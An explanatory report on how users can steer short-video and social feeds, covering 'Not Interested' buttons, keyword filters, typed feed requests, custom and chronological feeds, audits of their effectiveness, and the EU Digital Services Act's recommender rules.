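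The same feature can be acceptable under one of these views and objectionable under another. If Dana asks the app to lock her out at eleven, she endorses the lock and nobody has manipulated her, but at half past eleven she has fewer options. If the app secretly replaced her gossip clips with woodworking lessons, she might be glad of the change a year later, but she would still have been manipulated.

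## The controls users are given and how well they work

If Dana's viewing misleads the app about what she wants, she can try to correct it directly. On TikTok, for example, she could respond to unwanted videos about her relative's illness by pressing "Not Interested" on them, filtering out words, turning down a broad topic, refreshing the whole feed, or unfollowing or blocking accounts. Each control acts on a different part of the recommender:

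| Control | What Dana specifies | What it probably changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Interested | One video | Lowers the scores of similar videos | The app has to guess which videos are similar |
| Keyword filter | Words or hashtags | Removes matching candidates | Videos that don't use those words |
| Topic slider | A broad subject | Changes how often the subject appears | Anything narrower than the subject |
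| Refresh | Nothing | Discards past behavior as a guide | New behavior can rebuild the same profile |
| Unfollow | One account | Removes one sign of interest | What she has already watched |
| Block | One account | Removes that account's videos | Similar videos from other accounts |

Platforms describe these tools only in general terms, so the third column is partly an inference from how recommenders work. There is some direct evidence for the "Not Interested" button. TikTok lists pressing it among the responses its models predict, alongside likes, comments and skips. A press therefore probably joins Dana's history and also gives the model another example of a rejected video. The model then predicts a higher chance of rejection for similar videos, which lowers their scores.

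A keyword filter can work without predicting what a user will like. Once a user enters a word, the app can drop every video whose caption or hashtags contain it, however high the video's score. According to TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025), a newer "Smart Keyword Filter" also catches synonyms, and TikTok planned to double the limit to 200 keywords.

An invented example shows how differently the two controls behave. Dana either filters the word "chemo" or presses "Not Interested" on enough illness videos to halve the scores of the rest:

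| Candidate | Score before | With the filter | After "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's diary, captioned "chemo, day 3" | 0.90 | removed | 0.45 |
| Hospital video with no caption | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Cake recipe, captioned "baking for a chemo fundraiser" | 0.60 | removed | 0.60 |
| Chisel tutorial | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The keyword filter removes a harmless recipe and leaves the hospital video at the top of the feed. The button handles both correctly here, but only because the model rated the hospital video as similar. With the button, the diary can still be recommended at a score of 0.45, which can rise again if Dana watches something like it, while the filter blocks the diary until she deletes the word.

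TikTok's Manage Topics settings cover more than ten popular subjects, including travel, nature and sports. TikTok says the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". They are also too broad for many purposes, since a single sports setting can't separate football from sports betting. ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content* describes a test of a similar setting for AI-generated videos.

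Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, starts from the app's estimate of a person's interests. It launched for Reels in December 2025 and later expanded to the Explore page and the main feed. The Next Web (2026) reports that users can see and adjust an AI-generated summary of the topics influencing their recommendations. In June 2026, Instagram was working on buttons under each Reel for requesting more or fewer like it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that by November, users could opt in or out of particular topics.

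Refreshing the feed is the most drastic option. TikTok says this lets people explore "entirely new sides of TikTok", but the company's introduction to the recommender doesn't specify which records the app stops using. Even a complete reset would only give Dana a new user's feed, which might include some videos about illness.

### Unfollowing as a comparison

In a KAIST master's thesis, *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"*, Hong (2025) sorts controls by whether an algorithm has to interpret them. Word filters and blocks need no interpretation, but "Not Interested" buttons, topic sliders and plain-language requests do. Unfollowing needs none on a follow-based app, where its effect is immediate and visible, but on TikTok it only withdraws one of many signals. Boeker and Urman point out that a user can undo a like or unfollow an account but can't "unwatch" a video.

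Unfollowing is clear but imprecise. If the illness videos come from Dana's cousin, she can't unfollow the cousin to get rid of them without also losing the photos of the kitchen. A "Not Interested" button could in principle remove videos about illness while keeping the cousin's other posts.

### Testing the button on accounts with the same past

Kaplan and colleagues, at Northeastern University, published a careful test of TikTok's button in May 2026. They ran automated accounts in the phone app and chose three topics. Cooking is popular and mostly harmless, fitness videos can promote unrealistic bodies, and sports betting can feed an addiction. A language model judged from each video's text whether it was on topic. Each of the 15 runs, five per topic, had three phases:

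1. One account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds. Another new account skipped everything.
2. The researchers copied the first account's For You viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently. Over the next 200 videos, two of these clones skipped everything, and two pressed "Not Interested" on every video about the topic.
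3. One clone of each kind carried on as before for another 200 videos. The other began watching videos on the topic again.

The feeds adapted quickly in the first phase. Videos on the topic reached 44.5% of the feed for cooking, 44.5% for betting and 38% for fitness. For the accounts that skipped everything, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for betting and fitness.

In a separate test with cooking, the researchers also had some clones keep watching. Two accounts followed each script, for a total of 400 videos:

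| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Pressing the button fewer than ten times per account reduced cooking videos to about the level of a feed with no personalization. This happened even though these accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, which by itself would have encouraged TikTok to show more.

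To check whether two shares differed by more than chance, Kaplan and colleagues used a standard test that divides the difference by its expected random variation:

$$z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of videos, and $p$ is the share in both groups combined. Comparing skipping with the button gives a $z$ of 5.2, well above the 2.58 required for 99% confidence. But the formula treats each video as an independent draw, and in a personalized feed one cooking video can lead to another, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies.

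Repeating the experiment with fresh accounts is a better safeguard, and the results of those repeats were less clear-cut. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs and about as well in the other five.

### When an account starts watching again

The third phase tested what happens when someone rejects a topic and later starts watching videos about it again. The researchers counted a *relapse* when the account that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin account, which was still rejecting them.

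| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Across all topics, 11 of 15 accounts relapsed after skipping and 5 of 15 after pressing the button. The button seems to have a longer-lasting effect, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

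An account could count as having relapsed even if the topic filled only a small part of its feed. If the account still rejecting the topic saw 10 relevant videos out of 200, the other account needed about 25 to count. That would be 12.5% of its feed, far below the 44.5% that cooking reached in the first phase. An account that went from 10 videos to 20 would not have counted, so the table may leave out some smaller increases.

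Betting may have had fewer relapses because TikTok restricts gambling content. Betting videos are also rare in an ordinary feed, which could give accounts fewer chances to resume watching them. But fitness videos were just as rare in the baseline feeds, and fitness relapsed almost as often as cooking.

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* reports that rejected topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the "Not Interested" button. But every account in the experiment that stopped rejecting a topic also started watching it, so the results show that watching a topic can override an earlier rejection. They don't show whether a rejection wears off by itself. Testing that would require accounts that press the button for a while and then skip videos on the topic without pressing it.

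Whether the override is a fault depends on why the person is watching. If Dana rejected recipes in January and enjoys them in June, she would probably want the app to recommend them again. Someone trying to give up gambling might want their rejection of gambling videos to stay in force even if they watch some on a bad evening months later. The button doesn't let users say which kind of rejection they mean. A keyword filter is closer to what the person avoiding gambling needs, because watching doesn't weaken it.

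One of the 28 Instagram users Hong interviewed had a milder form of this problem. This person watched craft videos as if mesmerized, felt afterwards that they were a waste of time, and used "Not Interested" to get rid of them. The Northeastern accounts that pressed the button did much the same, watching each video to the end and then rejecting it, and the button worked as long as they kept pressing it. A person who keeps watching but gets tired of pressing it may see the craft videos return.

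### Why users say the button fails

Many people say these controls don't work. *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025), a study of 14 TikTok users interviewed between December 2022 and February 2023, uses the term "algorithmic persistence" for unwanted content that keeps coming back. Participants found that keyword filters could block words but not whole genres. The title's complaint about the influence of a single search is plausible, because Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a guide for TikTok users, lists searches among the signals the app learns from, and the Northeastern accounts got heavily personalized feeds after searching for one topic.

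In 2022, Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's feedback tools with 22,722 volunteers and concluded in *Does this button work?* that the controls were ineffective. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) summarized interview research in which users generally found platforms' tools ineffective and got results only through sustained effort. The buttons also help only after an unwanted video has appeared, and users often couldn't tell what pressing one had done.

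Kaplan and colleagues argue that their results and the complaints can both be right, because a statistically significant change may still fall short of what people expect. By their figures, cooking videos fell by 84%, to 4.75% of the videos shown. Someone who watches 90 videos a day would still get about four of them. Four videos a day on a subject could feel like no reduction at all to a person who pressed the button because that subject is painful.

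People also can't compare their feed with the one they would have had without pressing the button. They notice the illness videos that still appear but not the ones the button prevented, which can make it seem less effective than it is. The button can also get too much credit. The Northeastern accounts that only skipped cooking videos also got fewer of them, so a user who pressed the button during that decline might attribute the whole improvement to it.

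Most people are also less consistent than a bot. The automated accounts rejected every video they recognized as on-topic and had no competing interests. Dana might reject two illness videos, watch a third because the patient reminds her of someone, and scroll past the fourth while talking to a colleague. In the interviews, a baseball fan who couldn't get rid of cheerleader videos attributed them to an interest in baseball. That explanation is plausible if the recommender places videos with overlapping audiences close together.

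The biggest difficulty may be that one button has to express many different objections. Hong's participants pressed it for reasons that a model would struggle to infer from the video:

- One person enjoyed dance videos but had seen too many of the same challenge.
- A fan of a particular dance style rejected a dancer whose moves were too powerful.
- Several people wanted to avoid college entrance exams, which brought back bad memories of school.
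- One had been rejecting posts about a personality type that an ex-girlfriend belonged to.

The model removes too much if it treats the first press as a dislike of dance, and almost nothing if it treats the last as a dislike of a single creator. Asking users for a reason would help, and some platforms do. But Hong warns that a longer process would deter people, since they press the button to get away from a video quickly. They may also not want to share personal reasons with the app, such as the one about the ex-girlfriend.

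### Folk theories and strategic viewing

When an app gives little feedback, users come up with their own explanations of how it behaves, which researchers call *folk theories*. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, found ten of them in interviews with 40 Facebook users. Hong's participants had theories about the "Not Interested" button. Some thought it took effect only after several presses, perhaps five. Others believed that popular subjects had too many posts for the app to hide, or that Instagram didn't care as long as people kept looking.

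Another theory was that watching a video cancels out a later press of the button. One participant could reject a gossip post after a glance at its cover image, but had to watch a Reel to the end to find out what it was, and suspected that this made the button less effective. The theory is reasonable because finishing a video normally counts as a sign of interest, but on TikTok the button greatly reduced cooking videos even after full views. A full view may still weaken the button's effect somewhat. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its accounts pressed the button without watching first.

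Participants also liked the button because they believed it affected only their own feeds. Some avoided "Dislike" or "Report" out of concern for the creator. But on a platform that trains one model on everybody's responses, the button probably affects other people's feeds too. If many people reject a video, the model can learn to predict that similar viewers will reject it too, and the platform can show it to fewer of them. One person's press contributes only a tiny amount to this effect.

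People who believe the app learns from their viewing may change how they watch. Two of Hong's participants tried not to open posts they disliked, and pressed "Not Interested" from the preview page instead. TikTok users in the 2025 interview study deliberately rewatched videos to get more like them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Train Your TikTok* recommends searching for a missing interest and following one or two related accounts. The audits suggest this advice is sound, because both searches and follows can change a feed a good deal.

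*Strategic viewing* means choosing what to watch partly for its effect on the future feed. Suppose Dana would get 2 points of enjoyment from a gossip clip, but she expects it to bring three more clips that would each annoy her by 1 point. She skips it because the expected annoyance outweighs the enjoyment. She might also rewatch a dull chisel tutorial, accepting some boredom now in the hope of getting better tutorials later.

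When a user watches strategically to shape her feed, her behavior reflects the feed she wants more than the videos she enjoys. That could be an improvement if the app could detect it, but a strategic skip looks the same as a bored one, and deliberately replaying a dull tutorial looks like enthusiasm. Strategic viewing also takes away one of the main attractions of an interest-graph feed, which is that people can use it without thinking. Interviews can establish that some people watch this way but not how many, so it is unclear how much of the platforms' data is affected.

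### How many people use the controls

TikTok reported in its 2025 EU risk assessment that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered keywords or hashtags as of March that year. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) quote the figure in *Measuring Risk*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report, and argue that it can't show whether the filters work.

The available figures give a rough idea of how many people use TikTok's filters. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok had 178 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2025, 8 million more than in the first half. The 2.6 million people who had used a filter were therefore about 1.5% of the 170 million users in the first half. TikTok says people have used the filters more than 190 million times worldwide, but one person may account for many of those uses.

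The share of people who use filters doesn't show how well the filters work. It may be low because most users have nothing they want to block or don't know that the option exists. The "Not Interested" button is also easy to miss, because people reach it by holding a finger on the video or opening the Share menu. The share could also rise because the filters are failing, for example if many more people filtered "chemo" because illness videos kept getting through.

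*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) makes the same criticism of TikTok's user tools, describing them as "measured by adoption, not effect". In November 2026, the European Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok's measures against harmful runs of similar videos are inadequate.

Internal documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok ran controlled experiments on its screen-time tools. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends. Chapman and Steinberg also report that TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. The plaintiffs chose most of the documents released so far, and TikTok hasn't had a full opportunity to present its own evidence. Still, given these experiments, the company could almost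 certainly run similar ones on its feed controls.

TikTok could test keyword filters by delaying them for a week for a random half of the people who set one up, then comparing how many unwanted videos each half saw. It would have to count those videos by subject rather than by keyword, because otherwise a filter for "chemo" would appear to work perfectly even if hospital videos without captions kept appearing in Dana's feed.

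## Feeds that follow stated choices, or no profile at all

Most of the controls described so far require Dana to react to a video or choose from a short list of topics. Since late 2025, several platforms have also let people type what they want to see. Dana could write "fewer videos about cancer treatment, more woodworking", which is more precise than a topic slider and quicker than pressing "Not Interested" on every hospital video. She could also let someone other than the platform choose her posts, or switch to a feed that doesn't use a profile of her.

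### Typing a request

Instagram's Your Algorithm lets people type topics they want to see more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), a change applies to Reels, Explore and the main feed at once. Posts shown because of a chosen topic carry a label such as "From Running", which gives users some evidence that their request had an effect. But the control covers only topics, so users can't request more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

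Facebook added a chatbot prompt that lets users add or remove interests on 13 October 2026 (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The prompt applies to both the main feed and Reels, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

Other platforms' requests differ in where they apply and how long they last:

| Platform | What the user does | What changes | How long it lasts |
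|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Types topics to see more or less of | Reels, Explore and the main feed | No end date given |
| Threads | Publishes a post starting with "Dear Algo" | The user's Threads feed | Three days |
| YouTube | Describes a feed in a prompt | A separate feed next to the normal one | Until it goes unused for 30 days |

Threads is Meta's text-based rival to X. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests using Dear Algo for passing interests, such as a live basketball game or a TV show someone hasn't caught up on. Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. Reposting works only because the requests are public, which makes the feature a poor choice for Dana, who would have to announce that she wanted fewer posts about her relative's illness.

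Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says the app rejects some requests, mainly because the content isn't allowed or there isn't enough of it. He also says that engaging with a lot of the requested posts should train the main algorithm to keep showing them (Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*), so a request can affect the feed beyond the three days it lasts.

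YouTube has a similar arrangement. Its custom feeds are separate from the normal Home feed, but YouTube adds videos watched in them to the user's ordinary history, where they may influence Home recommendations. The feature began as a test in November 2025 with one feed per person, and YouTube later raised the limit to eight, according to Social Media Today. It requires a watch and search history, so people who have paused or deleted theirs for privacy reasons can't use it (PPC Land's *youtube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*).

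X introduced custom timelines in April 2026, at first for paying subscribers on iPhones. They cover more than 75 topics and use Grok, X's AI model. X says the timelines work better for topics a user already engages with, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). On both YouTube and X, then, a stated choice adds to the inferred profile rather than replacing it.

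### From a sentence to a ranking

To act on a typed request, a platform has to convert it into something a recommender can calculate. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, describe a system for a shopping app that would work much the same way for videos. Suppose Dana types "more woodworking, no illness, nothing over ten minutes". The system takes these steps:

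1. A language model reads the request along with the items Dana has just seen and her earlier requests. It sorts her wishes into things she wants and things she doesn't, and into strict rules and looser preferences.
2. A filter removes every candidate that breaks a strict rule, such as the ten-minute limit.
3. A matching tool scores the remaining candidates. It compares the embedding of each item's description with the embedding of what Dana wants, and also looks for relevant patterns in her history.
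4. Another tool subtracts a penalty from items that resemble what she wants to avoid.

If $m$ is the match with the request, $h$ the match with the relevant part of her history, and $d$ the resemblance to what she doesn't want, the final score is

$$\text{score} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)h - \beta d$$

The engineers choose $\alpha$, which balances the request against the history, and $\beta$, which sets the size of the penalty. Here is an invented example with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1:

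| Candidate | Match with request | Match with history | Resemblance to illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel tutorial | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Cake recipe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Carpenter making toys for a children's ward | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Patient's diary | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.80 |
| Table build, 25 minutes | – | – | – | removed |

The carpenter's video fits one part of the request and conflicts with another. With a penalty weight $\beta$ below 0.8, it would rank above the recipe. Dana's sentence doesn't specify which should rank higher, so the engineers decide for her when they choose $\beta$.

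The system also has to combine new requests with old ones. If Dana later adds "and some pottery", it keeps woodworking and adds pottery. If she types "pottery instead", it looks for signs that she has changed her mind, such as the word "instead", and replaces only the preference that conflicts.

Tang and colleagues first tested this with simulated shoppers, played by the language model GPT-4.1. Each shopper had a particular product in mind and commented on five recommendations at a time, for up to five rounds. On data from the shopping site Taobao, the best version of the system found the product 41% of the time, compared with 18% for the best existing method. When the shopper began by looking for something else and switched in the third round, the same version's success rate fell to 23%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the switch left fewer rounds to find the right product. The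 test may also have been too easy, since GPT-4.1 both wrote the requests and interpreted them, and real people are probably vaguer.

A three-month live test on the homepage of a large Asian shopping platform produced much smaller changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Negative feedback | −0.71% |
| Variety of product categories shown | +0.88% |
| Variety of product categories clicked | +1.44% |
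| Page views | +0.56% |
| Value of sales | +1.40% |

About 57% of the requests on the platform were negative, so many people used the feature to get rid of things. A 0.71% drop in negative feedback is modest for a tool used mainly for that purpose. But if most shoppers never typed anything, the improvement for those who did would be larger than this average.

Requests may also be harder to follow for videos than for products. A seller lists a product's price and material, so the app can check them directly against a request. The app can check a video's length too, but it has to infer the video's subject, and can get it wrong. In *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, an Engadget reporter asked for snowboarding, and the first clip in Reels had a "snowboarding" label but showed freestyle skiing.

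### Sliders for topics and for surprise

X has also prototyped sliders. In June 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, posted a video of the prototype, in which Grok turns a prompt into percentages for topics such as science, gaming and sports, which the user can adjust. Bier said it was unclear whether people can express their preferences through such controls (Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026)).

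The doubt is reasonable, because a percentage sets how much of a topic appears but not which posts. If Dana asks for 30% woodworking and there are only enough good woodworking videos to fill 10% of her feed, the app has to show poor ones or ignore the setting. She also may not know what percentage she wants until she sees the result.

A slider could instead control how far the feed goes beyond a person's usual choices. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender with such a control. The system groups films by their descriptions and identifies the three groups a person has chosen from most often lately. At the default exploration setting, a list of ten films has four from those three groups and six from others.

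The headline result was that 72.7% of long-term users preferred the more adventurous lists. But these users weren't people. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played 300 users based on real viewing histories and chose between a list with exploration and one without. The 72.7% was also the highest of four results:

| Films in the user's history | Films in each list | Preferred exploration |
|---|---|---|
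| 10 | 5 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 37.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 72.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 60.8% |

Both kinds of list also rarely included films people were known to like. Bianchi hid some of the films each person had rated highly and checked whether the recommendations included any of them. For people with 50 films in their history, a standard recommender's list of ten included at least one hidden film 80% of the time. Lists from Bianchi's system did so 3% of the time without exploration and 2% with it, largely because the system picks films at random within each group. The experiment shows that a slider can make a list more varied, but gives little reason to think real viewers would prefer the result.

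### Asking while people watch

People may also forget that a control exists. *Compass* is a browser extension that puts typed requests into YouTube Shorts and keeps prompting people to revise them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) wanted feeds to reflect what people would choose after some thought, even if their viewing leads the recommender to suggest something else.

The user names a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". The extension compares that subject with a description of each upcoming video, which a language model writes from the video's details and three still images. If the match is uncertain, the extension asks the user while the video is playing. If a user dislikes a gaming clip after watching several, the extension may suggest avoiding video games.

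Compass can remove unwanted videos before they appear, but getting more of something is harder because YouTube controls the recommender. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" request, the extension searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube learns to recommend more of them. If YouTube still doesn't recommend enough, Compass inserts some into the feed.

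Barua and colleagues tested the extension for ten days with 15 people, who each used it in up to five half-hour sessions. Seven of them got a simpler version for comparison. This version also hid unwanted videos, and it steered YouTube once when someone made a request. To steer it again, the person had to open a settings page and press a button.

| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that matched a "See More" request | 49.3% | 20.3% |
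| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each person revised a request | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Times the extension steered YouTube, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

Compass inserted only about 13 videos per person, so most of the improvement probably came from YouTube responding to the simulated viewing. The variety of videos didn't differ significantly between the groups. The number of unwanted videos didn't either, which makes sense because both versions removed them.

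The seven people with the simpler version revised their requests only once between them. One forgot the system existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". Their feeds improved from session to session but were still less well matched at the end. Compass users made 73 of their 92 revisions in the feed and not on a settings page.

The study was small, most participants came from one university, and they used computers, while most people watch short videos on phones. Still, the difference in revisions is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that an occasional question during viewing leads to more revisions than a settings page that people have to remember.

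Most requests were for subjects, such as Beatles history or restaurants in New York. Participants rarely asked for a slower feed or for help with compulsive use. If Dana's problem is that she watches until one in the morning, a feed full of good chisel videos may make it worse.

### Letting someone else choose the posts

A user can pick a different algorithm instead of instructing the platform's own. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build *custom feeds*. Posts, follows and likes on Bluesky are public, so anyone can collect them and write a rule for selecting posts. When a user opens a custom feed, the app requests a list of posts from the builder's server, then fetches and displays them. One feed might show every post about hand tools in time order, while another might rank posts by how many of the user's friends liked them.

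This lets people choose an algorithm separately from a network. If Dana doesn't like how one feed ranks posts, she can switch to another and stay on the same network as her friends. Threads also has custom feeds, which Meta's *User Control* says can show posts about selected topics or from specific people, but Meta still runs the system behind them.

Barua and colleagues cite research finding that only a small fraction of users ever build their own feed on platforms that allow it. That fraction is a poor measure of how many people benefit, because one enthusiast can build a woodworking feed that thousands of others use. A better measure would be how many people still open a feed someone else built a month after adding it.

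Cost is a bigger obstacle to alternative feeds for short video than for text. A server that selects posts containing the word "chisel" is cheap to run, but a real alternative to the For You feed would need embeddings for millions of videos and would have to return results in less than half a second. Its operator also wouldn't automatically get any of the advertising revenue.

Privacy is also harder to protect. The builder of a Bluesky feed can learn which accounts open it and when, though the likes the feed might use for ranking are already public. To match TikTok's personalization, an outside video service would need something like Dana's viewing history, including the videos about her relative's illness, and she would have to trust two companies with it.

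A browser extension such as Compass works without the platform's cooperation, but it doesn't solve the privacy problem. To describe upcoming videos, Compass sends their details and still images to OpenAI's models. A model running on Dana's own device could keep that information private, but it would have to be fast enough to describe each video before she reached it.

### Turning the profile off

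The simplest way for a social-graph app to avoid using an inferred profile is to show posts from followed accounts, newest first. Facebook and Instagram offer this kind of feed. Meta also lets people snooze suggested posts for 30 days, after which they return unless snoozed again.

The best-known experiment with such a feed took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both apps, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't change measurably.

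A chronological feed favors accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral or necessarily better. If the 150 accounts Dana follows each post twice a day, she gets 300 new posts a day, and the newest 90 cover only about the last seven hours. A shop that posts every hour will nearly always be near the top, while her cousin's weekly photo is easy to miss.

The feed also inherits any flaws in the follow list, including follows that an algorithm encouraged, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

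Even so, the chronological feed is a usable alternative. Twitter users in the study by Milli and colleagues rated its tweets almost as highly as those the algorithm chose, so people may spend less time on a chronological feed without valuing it much less.

TikTok users who tried a less personalized feed for a week did enjoy it less. The two studies used different measures and can't be compared directly, but there is good reason to expect a bigger loss on a short-video app. Without a profile, a social-graph app still has the accounts each user chose to follow. A short-video app that doesn't rely on follows has nothing comparable, so it usually falls back on videos that are popular overall or nearby.

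Popularity works badly for anyone with unusual tastes. Suppose that 5% of users love tools. They finish 80% of chisel videos and 30% of dance clips, while everyone else finishes 25% of chisel videos and 50% of dance clips. Across all users, the finish rates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{chisels} &= 0.05\times 0.80 + 0.95\times 0.25 \approx 28\% \\
\text{dance} &= 0.05\times 0.30 + 0.95\times 0.50 = 49\%
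\end{aligned}$$

A feed that ranks by popularity shows everyone the dance clip. That suits most people, but Dana's chance of finishing the video she is shown drops from 80% to 30%. The more precisely a profile matches someone's tastes, the more that person loses by turning it off.

That makes turning off personalization unattractive even to people who object to profiling or want to cut down on use. Turning it off reduced problematic use in Masciantonio and Gugushvili's European experiment and overall use on Douyin. Part of that benefit may come from the feed being duller, which also gives people a reason to turn personalization back on.

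TikTok could fall back on the accounts people follow, but many users have had little reason to keep their follow lists up to date because those accounts supply so little of what they watch. Users who follow nobody would get an empty feed.

A short-video app could offer a better fallback without learning from anyone's behavior. It could ask people to choose a few topics, as TikTok does with new users, and show popular videos within those topics. Dana would get popular woodworking videos, though they wouldn't reflect her preference for chisels over lathes. The app could also offer more videos like the one on screen and delete the request when she closes the app. Neither option would suit her as well as the For You feed, but both would come much closer than videos chosen for everyone. Platforms that earn money from viewing time have little commercial reason to build these options well, though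 some laws now require large platforms to offer a feed without profiling.

### Ten seconds or an hour

What these options are worth depends on how much effort someone will make. Social Media Today expects most people to ignore Instagram's topic controls even though they say they want more control. People who do use them may give them only a few seconds:

| Option | Ten seconds of effort | An hour of effort |
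|---|---|---|
| Typed request | Raises or lowers one topic | Covers many topics, but later viewing may pull the feed away from them |
| Custom feed | Adds a feed that somebody else built | Creates a personal feed, which may need maintenance |
| Followed accounts, newest first | Removes the ranking but keeps every dull account | Removes the dull accounts too |
| Popular videos, no profile | Stops personalization | Adds little, because there is nothing to adjust |

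A typed request is usually the best choice for someone with ten seconds to adjust a short-video feed. It is more precise than a popularity feed and keeps what the app already does well. It works best on platforms where the request stays in effect. On Threads, Dana would have to repeat a request more than 100 times to keep it active for a year.

On a social-graph app, reviewing the follow list is the most effective way to spend an hour adjusting the feed. At 20 seconds per account, Dana could review all 150 accounts she follows in 50 minutes. Any account she unfollowed would stay out of her chronological feed until she followed it again, regardless of what she watched.

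She can't do the same for an inferred profile, even with an hour to spare. She could write a careful list of requests, but what she watched the next evening would give the model new evidence, and people in the Compass study rarely went back to a settings page to correct their feeds. She would probably do better to spread the hour over a year, answering an occasional ten-second question about the video she is watching. For that to work, the app has to ask, and it has to give her answers more weight than whether she watched to the end.

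## What the law requires and what outsiders can check

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission asked TikTok to base its recommendations more on what people say they want and less on how long they watch. The Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU) and enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations. The law's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X.

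### What the Digital Services Act requires

Five articles matter most for a feed like TikTok's:

| Article | What the platform must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender, why some count more than others, and how users can change them | The actual weights |
| 34 | Assess at least once a year whether its design creates serious risks, for example to minors or to mental well-being | How to measure those risks |
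| 35 | Reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Which measures to choose |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | How good that version has to be |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers data for studying the risks | How much a platform can hold back as confidential |

A platform can meet much of Article 27 with a general description. TikTok, for example, says publicly that finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest. But that statement is the same for every user, so it doesn't explain why Dana got a hospital video tonight.

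Under Articles 34 and 35, the platform writes its own risk assessment and chooses its own countermeasures. It also pays an independent auditor to review them. The Commission can then disagree, as it has with TikTok.

Article 38 lets users opt out of recommendations based on an inferred profile. When people in the EU turn off personalization on TikTok, the For You feed shows videos that are popular in their area and worldwide. The law doesn't require the non-personalized feed to be the default, and TikTok can comply even if that feed suits Dana badly.

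Article 38 also doesn't specify how long a user's choice must last. A Dutch court addressed this in 2025, when the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when people reopened them. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct way to choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day for noncompliance, up to €5 million. The court treated the automatic return as a *dark pattern*, an interface design that interferes with people's free choice. Meta said it would appeal. The ruling came from a fast procedure for provisional orders, so it didn't settle the law even in the Netherlands.

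The ruling matters most to people who make a choice once and expect it to last. If Dana opened Instagram ten times a day, she would have to select the chronological feed 3,650 times a year if the app required her to choose it each time.

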